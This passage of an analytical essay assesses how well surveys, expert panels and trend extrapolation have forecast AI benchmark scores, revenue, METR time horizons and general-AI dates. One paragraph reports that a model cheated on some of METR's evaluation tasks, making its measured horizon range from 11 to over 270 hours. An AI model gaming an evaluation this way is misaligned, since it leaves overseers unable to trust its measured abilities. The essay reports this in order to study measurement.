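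Some relevant information was also secret. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, one participant recalls withdrawing from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Their withdrawal kept that knowledge out of the crowd's median, and a trend fitted to published scores could not have included it either.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and domain experts exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group substantially changed the other's views. Questions that resolve later will test which group's AI forecasts are more accurate. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave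 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey covered a shorter period and had very different respondents. Its 421 participants answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through the organizers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. The errors in this table come from the results Epoch AI published. Figures in brackets use the values the survey gave after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December.

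| Question | Latest value | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (score) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 (0.52) |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 55 (71.7) | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 25.9 (9.2) |
| Cybench (%) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (%) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (%) | 2 (24) | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7) |
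| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($ billion) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem (%) | 0.38 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, often by a wide margin. It did much worse than no-change on public concern, where even a forecast of zero would have been closer. Forecasters expected concern to jump, partly because of job losses and safety fears, but there was no upward trend. Concern averaged 0.45% from March to December 2024 and 0.38% over the last four months.

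The near-perfect result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was mostly luck. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high after it. AI Futures Project counts 138 ranked respondents who forecast before o3 and 275 after. The overall median fell between the two groups' medians, very close to the outcome. Compared with assuming no change from the latest score available to each group, the median forecast was closer to the outcome by roughly 9 points before o3 and 7 points after it. These improvements are much less impressive than the overall comparison, in which the median was off by 0.7 points and a no-change forecast by 38.7.

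The choice of starting value also matters on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) does not count o3's 71.7% because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best score from a single attempt rose from 55% to 62% during December. A forecast of no change would have been off by 26 points starting from 55%, 19 from 62%, or 9 from 71.7%, compared with 7 for the median forecast.

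The survey gave respondents a record of 35% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45% reduces the error from assuming no change from 47 points to 37. Respondents might also have forecast more than 62% if they had known about the higher score.

The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast errors on OSWorld partly reflect how much easier or harder the test became.

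The no-change forecast gives no chance of any increase in OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its models. Three of the four ratings rose, so this forecast gets the worst possible Brier score of 1, compared with 0.26 for the medians. But whether the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks counts as having risen is a matter of judgment. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about this rating to have no valid answer. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Without this question, the medians' average score would improve to 0.14.

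### Building a trend baseline for the survey

The survey had no official trend forecast to compare with its respondents' forecasts, but readers can build one from the figures that respondents saw, at least for OSWorld and revenue.

OSWorld's best score was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of the year. If we treat these scores as eight months apart and extend the trend another 12 months, a straight line gives 42.9% and a logistic curve gives 53.5%. Constant percentage growth, which doubles the score every eight months, gives 69.4%.

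The revenue extrapolation works company by company:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. The same percentage growth for another 16 months gives $18.2 billion.
- Anthropic's was $0.1 billion in September 2023, and reports projected $1 billion for the end of 2024. Continuing that growth for a year gives $6.3 billion.
- xAI had only one reading, $0.1 billion, so its revenue stays there.

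These add up to $24.6 billion. Extending straight lines through the same figures gives only $9.4 billion.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | OSWorld (%) | Error | Revenue ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5 | 48.1 | 4.7 | 25.7 |
| Straight line | 42.9 | 29.7 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Logistic curve | 53.5 | 19.1 | | |
| Constant percentage growth | 69.4 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 5.8 |
| Median respondent | 60 | 12.6 | 16 | 14.4 |

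Extrapolating constant percentage growth was more accurate than the median respondent on both questions, while extrapolating a straight line was less accurate on both. Whether trends or people look better therefore depends on the choice of scale. Percentage growth was a reasonable choice in advance for revenue, because companies and markets usually grow in proportion to their size. The case for it was much weaker for OSWorld. The same curve passes 100%, the maximum score, about four months after the forecast date, so its small error is partly due to when the forecast ended.

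The median forecasts were close to the average of the two extreme trends, a straight line and constant percentage growth. That average is 56% for OSWorld and $17 billion for revenue, and the median forecasts were 60% and $16 billion. Some respondents may have thought in amounts and others in percentages. Averaging avoided the worst error but also made the forecasts miss the faster growth that occurred.

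These baselines use two or three readings per series, and small changes in the data alter them greatly. A forecaster who used only OpenAI's last two readings, $3.4 billion in June and $3.6 billion in August 2024, would have projected $5.7 billion for OpenAI instead of $18.2 billion. FrontierMath had no usable trend, because it was only about a month old when its record jumped from 2% to 24%.

### How sure the respondents were

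Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the intervals should contain the actual outcomes.

| Question | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
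| Revenue | 58% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, which is almost exactly right, but for revenue it is much too low. However, all respondents to a question face the same outcome, so one surprising year can make more than a hundred people look overconfident at once. Only about a third of respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

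Forecasters' beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive did not predict their accuracy over the year. Those who expected it by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been chance. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that this will lead to human-level AI soon. Several AI Futures Project staff ranked near the top, including one in tenth place. They did well on the questions about Cybench and public concern, and their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

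The organizers ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, and the correct answers to most questions depend on the state of AI at the end of the year.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger series of surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, who receive new questions every month. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI has already surpassed some of them.

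| Question | Panel forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
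| Share of work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath and revenue results and the 5.7% figure come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd is a writer on AI and a member of the panel. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, more than most panelists did, and the record passed that level a year early.

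A trend would have done better on the time horizon. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it had to double about every 216 days. That is slower than any of METR's three doubling times from January, which would have given these forecasts if applied to the 80% horizon:

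- 196 days, fitted since 2019: 3.7 hours by the end of 2026
- 131 days, fitted since 2023: 5.8 hours
- 89 days, fitted since 2024: 10.9 hours

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert had forecast only about 18 minutes more than that for the end of the remaining seven months or so. Todd had forecast 6 hours, close to the 131-day trend. The panel's forecasts were even further from the trend on longer tasks. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. A horizon that doubled every 196 days from April 2026 would reach 8 hours in August 2027.

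The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less informative than the gap between 14% and 33% makes it look. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's set of problems shortly after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment there that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The standard error is therefore about 12 points.

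The leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, or 7%. A no-change forecast would therefore have been further from 33% than the experts' forecast of 14%. Todd gives a higher record, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

In questions about the best score, noise also looks like progress. If ten equally good models each take a short test, some will score above their true ability by luck, and only the highest score counts. A forecaster should therefore expect the record on a small benchmark to rise somewhat just because more models take it.

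The forecast for AI-assisted work shares a problem with the AI Digest survey. Panelists saw a starting value of 2% from an early version of a study, which Murphy and colleagues later replaced with 4.1% for November 2024. A forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 therefore looked like a doubling but was almost unchanged from the corrected value. If the outcome of 5.7% was measured comparably, the true growth was about 40%. The panelists expected too much growth, but their forecast was still too low because they started from the wrong value.

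### Why early scores make forecasts look too low

Most of these panel questions have not reached their deadlines, and that biases the record so far. The best score on a benchmark can only rise. If a forecast for 2030 is too low, the best score may pass it as early as 2026, but a forecast that is too high cannot be proven wrong until the end of 2030. An early check will therefore find many underestimates and hardly any overestimates, even if forecasters made both equally often.

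Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be an example. He thinks it may be too high, but it cannot count as a miss yet. The questions from the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey have less of this bias because their dates had arrived. Forecasters still underestimated AI benchmark results in 2022 and revenue in 2025, but the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much closer to balanced.

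### AI 2027 and other public predictions

The AI 2027 scenario described one detailed course of events, so its predictions are easier to check than a wide probability distribution. Todd reports that AI Futures Project graded the scenario and found that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. At that pace, a development due after 12 months in the scenario takes 13 to 17 months.

Todd considers this one of the most accurate AI forecasts of the period. However, the grade comes from the organization that published the scenario, and it averages many kinds of prediction, so choosing or weighting them differently could change the result. The scenario also described its authors' single most likely path, which was earlier than their median expectation. Progress 10 to 30% slower than that path is therefore weaker evidence about their full forecasts than it seems.

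Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The AI Digest respondents and the superforecasters on the expert panel also forecast too little revenue growth, so averaging all these forecasts would not have removed the error.

Some of the largest misses were on events with no series of measurements to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to confirm it formally. FrontierMath scores were the obvious trend to consult, but Todd had expected a gap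 between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and he could not have estimated the size of that gap from a trend.

Extrapolation did well at predicting when AI would rival the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that people who extend trend lines on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had long expected AI to beat those forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute's analysis in July 2026 suggested parity with superforecasters. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

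Not everyone accepts that the milestone has arrived. *The copier line* recounts an objection from the company Good Judgment that ForecastBench's superforecaster scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024. AI systems kept improving while the human score stayed fixed, so the comparison may not show how the two would do on the same questions today. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had also disputed the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about when AI would overtake them. The trend seems to have predicted the benchmark result well, but whether AI has overtaken human forecasters more broadly depends on what counts as beating them.

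### What people add to the trend

Most of the forecasters in these records used trends themselves, so it is misleading to treat the records as a contest between people and trends. Many AI Digest respondents forecast revenue by extending past growth rates. On RE-Bench, those with forecasts near the middle tended to rely on past rates of improvement, although they did not all calculate the same rate. Some of those who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that benchmark scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve.

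By contrast, some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts did not extrapolate. They wrote that the tasks looked hard, or that companies, wary of scrutiny, would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark. The median forecast was 20 points too low, its largest miss on a percentage benchmark. A handful of explanations cannot prove that ignoring the trend caused the miss, but the argument about incentives, though plausible, was evidently a poor reason to expect slow progress.

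A more useful test asks whether people's departures from a trend improve it. For a single question, one can write:

outcome − trend = *k* × (people's forecast − trend)

If *k* is 1, the people made exactly the right adjustment. A value between 0 and 1 means that they moved in the right direction but too far, and a value above 1 means that they did not move far enough. If *k* is negative, they moved the wrong way. The AI Digest survey gives these values:

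| Question and trend | Trend | People | Outcome | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, constant percentage growth ($ billion) | 24.6 | 16 | 30.4 | −0.7 |
| OSWorld, logistic curve (%) | 53.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 2.9 |
| OSWorld, constant percentage growth (%) | 69.4 | 60 | 72.6 | −0.3 |
| Public concern, no trend (%) | 0.38 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.15 |

Respondents adjusted the revenue trend down when they should have adjusted it up. They were right to expect an increase in public concern, but the increase they forecast was more than six times too large. For OSWorld, whether their judgment helped depends entirely on which trend it is compared with. To learn whether people generally improve on a trend, a researcher would have to estimate *k* across many questions and fix the trend rule before the outcomes are known.

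Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and his forecasts were too low. Averaging the two possible slopes was reasonable, and it would have worked well if growth had slowed. He also names a mistake that was easier to avoid. At low scores, he had treated a rise from 10% to 20% as much larger than a rise from 2% to 4%, though both are doublings and may reflect similar improvements in ability. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

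### How few separate tests there are

The AI Digest survey collected at most about 4,000 forecasts, but they were scored against only ten outcomes. Adding respondents makes the crowd's median more precise but doesn't add outcomes to test it against. Scores on the five benchmarks are also correlated, as Epoch AI notes, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If the forecast errors on the five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, together they provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent questions.

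The records from different projects also overlap. The AI Digest survey and the expert panel both include questions on FrontierMath and on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faster progress after 2024 probably explains many of the low forecasts in both, so it would be a mistake to count each one as a separate failure of human judgment or a separate success for extrapolation.

If people were closer than a trend rule on 60% of AI questions, that would be a useful advantage, but it would take about 100 independent questions to distinguish it from chance. The surveys so far provide the equivalent of perhaps ten, after allowing for how closely their questions are related. They are still good evidence that a flat forecast is a bad choice for fast-rising AI benchmarks over a year or more, because its errors there were so large. They can't yet show whether a careful crowd forecast is more accurate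 than a careful trend extrapolation.

Survey organizers could make faster progress on this by publishing one or two trend forecasts with each question before anyone answers, along with the data and rule behind them. This would prevent anyone from choosing the trend's scale after seeing the results. Seeing the trend could also change respondents' answers. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, the tournament participant suspected that showing current values on an earlier forecasting website had pulled less informed people's forecasts down towards those values. Organizers could avoid this by showing the trend to only a random half of the respondents, which would also let them measure how much seeing it improves forecasts.

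## From a trend to the date of a capability milestone

A milestone question asks when a trend will reach a given value, whereas most of the survey questions in the last section asked for the value on a given date. A forecaster can use the same fitted trend for both, but for a milestone has to convert errors in the trend's level and slope into errors in months.

### Finding the crossing

If a quantity doubles at a constant pace, the calculation is short:

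crossing date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

Suppose the milestone is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The milestone is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. The table gives the date the trend reaches the milestone under each of the three doubling times METR published in January 2026, and how that date changes if Opus 4.6's true horizon was half or twice the estimate.

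| Doubling time | Level 12 hours | Level 6 hours | Level 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | April 2027 | October 2026 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | October 2027 | February 2027 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | September 2028 | August 2027 |

A twofold error in the level shifts the date by one doubling time, however far away the threshold is. The date error caused by a wrong slope grows with the distance to the threshold. If the doubling time is 10% too short, the forecast wait is also 10% too short, by 50 days for the working-month threshold and 97 days for the working-year threshold, which is 7.4 doublings away. METR's interval for the middle trend's doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a date between March and October 2027 for the working month and between April 2028 and May 2029 for the working year.

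For a threshold this close, uncertainty about the current time horizon is the bigger problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 131 days, that range puts the crossing anywhere from July 2026 to November 2027. The human times for the longest tasks are also partly estimates. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the people METR timed for its original study ran out of time after eight hours, so no longer time could have been recorded.

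The date also depends on which trend is extrapolated. Starting from the one-hour horizon of February 2025, METR's original doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of one working month in May 2029. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks. A year of new measurements and a revised set of tasks moved the central date one to two years earlier.

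As with the growth curves earlier, the probability of a crossing is a weighted average of its probabilities under each trend. Suppose each of the three doubling times has a 30% chance of being right, there is a 10% chance that growth stops short of the threshold, and horizons along each path are typically off by a factor of 1.65, the figure used earlier for Opus 4.6. The chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 is then almost 100% with the 89-day trend, 98% with the 131-day trend, 36% with the 196-day trend and zero if growth stops. The weighted average is 70%. The median date is July 2027, when this average passes 50%. There is no mean date, because there is a 10% chance that the crossing never happens.

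### The horizons measured since February

The published record rises in jumps, because it changes only when a company releases a better model and METR has had time to test it. This makes the recorded crossing of a threshold later than the fitted line's. Measurement error makes it earlier, since the first model above a threshold is often one whose estimate happens to be too high.

The measurements since February barely distinguish the three trends. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the trends gave 17, 20 and 25 hours. METR's estimate for the model was at the limit of the test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

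The trends gave horizons of 20, 25 and 36 hours for June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some tasks. If the cheating runs count as failures, its horizon is about 11.3 hours, shorter than that of Opus 4.6. It is 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours, longer than a working month, if they count as successes. METR considers none of these three results robust. A milestone question therefore has to state in advance the set of tasks, the success rate and how cheating is counted.

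Todd later inferred from Anthropic's internal capability index that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam cited this estimate on 20 November, and the trends give 33, 55 and 113 hours for that date. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, it is closest to the slowest trend. But it is extrapolated from an index, so it can't confirm a trend the way a direct measurement could.

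A trend-based forecast can quickly become outdated, as Cotra's did. In mid-January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised that a little because growth might have sped up. After Opus 4.6's result, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The 131-day trend, which METR published two weeks after her forecast, would have given about 45 hours from the same starting point.

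Forecasts from other series have missed by more. *Think Fast*, a study of the tasks AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, fitted data from 2019 to April 2026 and projected that time horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The new model was much better at tasks that need many sequential reasoning steps. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated the test, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

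### How far the method carries over

These milestones were all points on the extrapolated series itself, so forecasting their dates only requires assuming that the trend continues. Most milestones people care about can't be dated without more assumptions.

| Milestone | Added assumption | A way to put a probability on it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the extrapolated benchmark | The trend continues | Errors of past forecasts over the same distance |
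| Score on a new benchmark | Models improve on both at related rates | How long earlier benchmarks took from a similar starting score |
| Real-world ability | Benchmark success carries over to actual work | The measured gap, and whether it is growing |
| General AI | Some level of the indicator is enough | A range of possible thresholds, with some chance that none is enough |

If AI systems have an 80% chance of reaching some benchmark score by a certain date, and a 50% chance of having the real ability when they do, multiplying the two gives a 40% chance that both happen by that date. The ability could also arrive by then without the benchmark score, so the forecaster has to add that chance to the 40%.

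A trend's growth rate often carries over to a new benchmark better than the time horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on WeirdML, the unusual machine-learning tasks described earlier. These horizons doubled about every five months, similar to METR's, but were almost four times as long for the same models. Using a threshold from one scale on the other without converting it would therefore shift the date by about two doublings, or ten months. The human times behind the two scales are not comparable. METR timed experienced contractors and let some of them use AI, while the WeirdML times are language models' estimates for a typical AI researcher working without AI, with no real timings to check them against.

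Very low benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much more ability AI models need to reach a milestone. In the logistic model behind Epoch AI's index, an AI model that scores 5% needs 2.9/α more units of ability to score 50%, where α is the benchmark's steepness. If ability rises by one unit a year, the wait is 2.9 years when α is 1 and only 1.5 years when α is 2. A few scores near zero are not enough to tell which value of α is right. A forecaster has to estimate α from similar benchmarks, or set aside the logistic model and look at how long scores on those benchmarks took to reach 50%.

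### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very poorly, he recommends basing the forecast on the task's difficulty, judged by how much computing power the brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to check answers.

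Erdil's main evidence is that people who extrapolated from current abilities kept missing new ones. A 2016 table of important AI capabilities by the researcher Andrew Ng leaves out programming, mathematics and question answering. Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks exposed to language models, took the 23% of those worth automating, and assumed savings of about 15% of their cost. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a better version of existing language models, but says it leaves out everything those models could not yet do.

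ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, provides a small test of his rule. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's July post *Claude Opus 5* reports 30.2%, and its September post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software.

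In March there was no trend to extend. Other benchmarks, which tend to saturate in one to three years, were probably the best guide, and they would have suggested a date somewhat too late. By late July there were two readings four months apart. A straight line through them gives 40% for early September, and a logistic curve gives 66%, close to the actual result. So extrapolation went from useless to quite accurate once models could do part of the test, as Erdil's rule implies. But this is only one benchmark, and the logistic curve might have done well by luck. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long inputs, so a forecast of the first score above 90% could have been right or wrong depending on whether the rules allowed that software.

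Erdil's alternative is much less precise. He treats the human brain as proof of how much computing is enough, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run and 10²⁴ operations in total to train over 30 years of life. AI developers passed that amount of training around 2023, so on this view they lack only an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers have used at most about 10³⁰ in total so far, and Erdil assumes that their search is equally likely to succeed in each of the 15 tenfold steps from there to 10⁴⁵. If their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

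The result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10⁴⁰, the same three steps would give 30%. Erdil also picked examples in which extrapolation failed, but did not count comparable failures of forecasts from first principles. His argument is still a strong reason not to treat a score near zero as a sign that a milestone is decades away.

### From benchmarks to real work

The gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work can be expressed in doublings, like any other error in the level. Naam compares horizons at 80% success. The horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks were 33 times as long as those for research work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Both gaps are slightly more than five doublings. If both horizons double every 131 days, AI would reach any given horizon on real work almost two years after reaching it on the benchmark.

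They may not. One example is tasks of one working day, or eight hours, at OpenAI. The rough horizons for October 2026, calculated earlier from OpenAI's data, were 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80% success.

| Success rate and growth | Eight-hour tasks at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 50%, doubling every 5 months as measured | Mid-2027 |
| 80%, doubling every 131 days as on METR's tasks | Mid-2028 |
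| 80%, at the pace measured from March to October | About 2036 |

The last date depends on a rise from 13 to 16 minutes over seven months, which is too small to measure the slope well. But the table shows that no one can date a claim such as "AI can do a day's research work" without specifying a success rate.

AI agents are also better at some parts of a job than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. If a milestone requires AI to do a whole job, it won't be reached until AI can do every essential part, so extrapolating average performance will give too early a date.

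Some obstacles don't shrink as the horizon grows. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a standard benchmark, citing code quality and breaches of project conventions. If that share stayed constant, AI could never meet the maintainers' standard on more than half of such work, so it would have no 80% horizon at any task length. Better training could reduce the share, but a trend in benchmark success doesn't show how quickly.

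According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This is a plausible reason for the gap to persist, so a forecaster should give separate probabilities to a constant gap and a growing one.

### Trend-based dates for general AI

With general AI, even the threshold is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Two of the changes were a shorter current doubling time (four months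 instead of 5.5) and a lower threshold (an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three).

With a constant doubling time and a starting horizon of about one hour, a horizon of one working year is 11 doublings away. The faster pace brings the date forward by about 16 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by another six months. Nobody had measured the threshold, and Kokotajlo lowered it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

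In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they looked at how fast uplift minus 1 doubles. An uplift of 1.5 would reach 5 after three such doublings. Uplift is a closer indicator of coding automation than horizon is, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift amounts to full automation.

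Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimate that AI had sped up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The methods behind this forecast gave the following dates.

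| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software research uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
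| Staff's own estimates of AI uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than five separate methods would normally provide, because several of them rest on recent data from one company. If METR overestimated the speed-up, more than one date would be too early. Lifland and colleagues say METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3, including causes other than AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to make the estimate. Outsiders cannot fully check it because of the redactions mentioned earlier. But several of the simple trends leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late.

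Another trend-based method compares progress with the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would put this transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, measured from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the transition would fall between August 2027 and December 2028.

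Others who accept much of the same evidence are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

Other methods give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the expert panel's median for general AI was 2050. On Metaculus, the median in July 2026 was October 2032. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND.

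Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as developers to build it, had a median date 69 years later in the same survey. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

But a stricter definition can't explain why the panel's date is so much later than AI Futures' dates. The panel forecast when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that this would happen before 2028.

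Both forecasts are conditional, and the conditions affect the gap between them in opposite directions. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050, which widens the gap. AI Futures' dates assume no deliberate slowdown, which explains some of the gap. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance in 2027 on that assumption, and gives a 25% chance to a slowdown that would rule it out, the unconditional chance is 45%.

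The panel also answered about six months before METR's November report, which changed many people's minds. Lifland's own median for a superhuman researcher had been about 2030, so new evidence accounts for perhaps three years of the difference.

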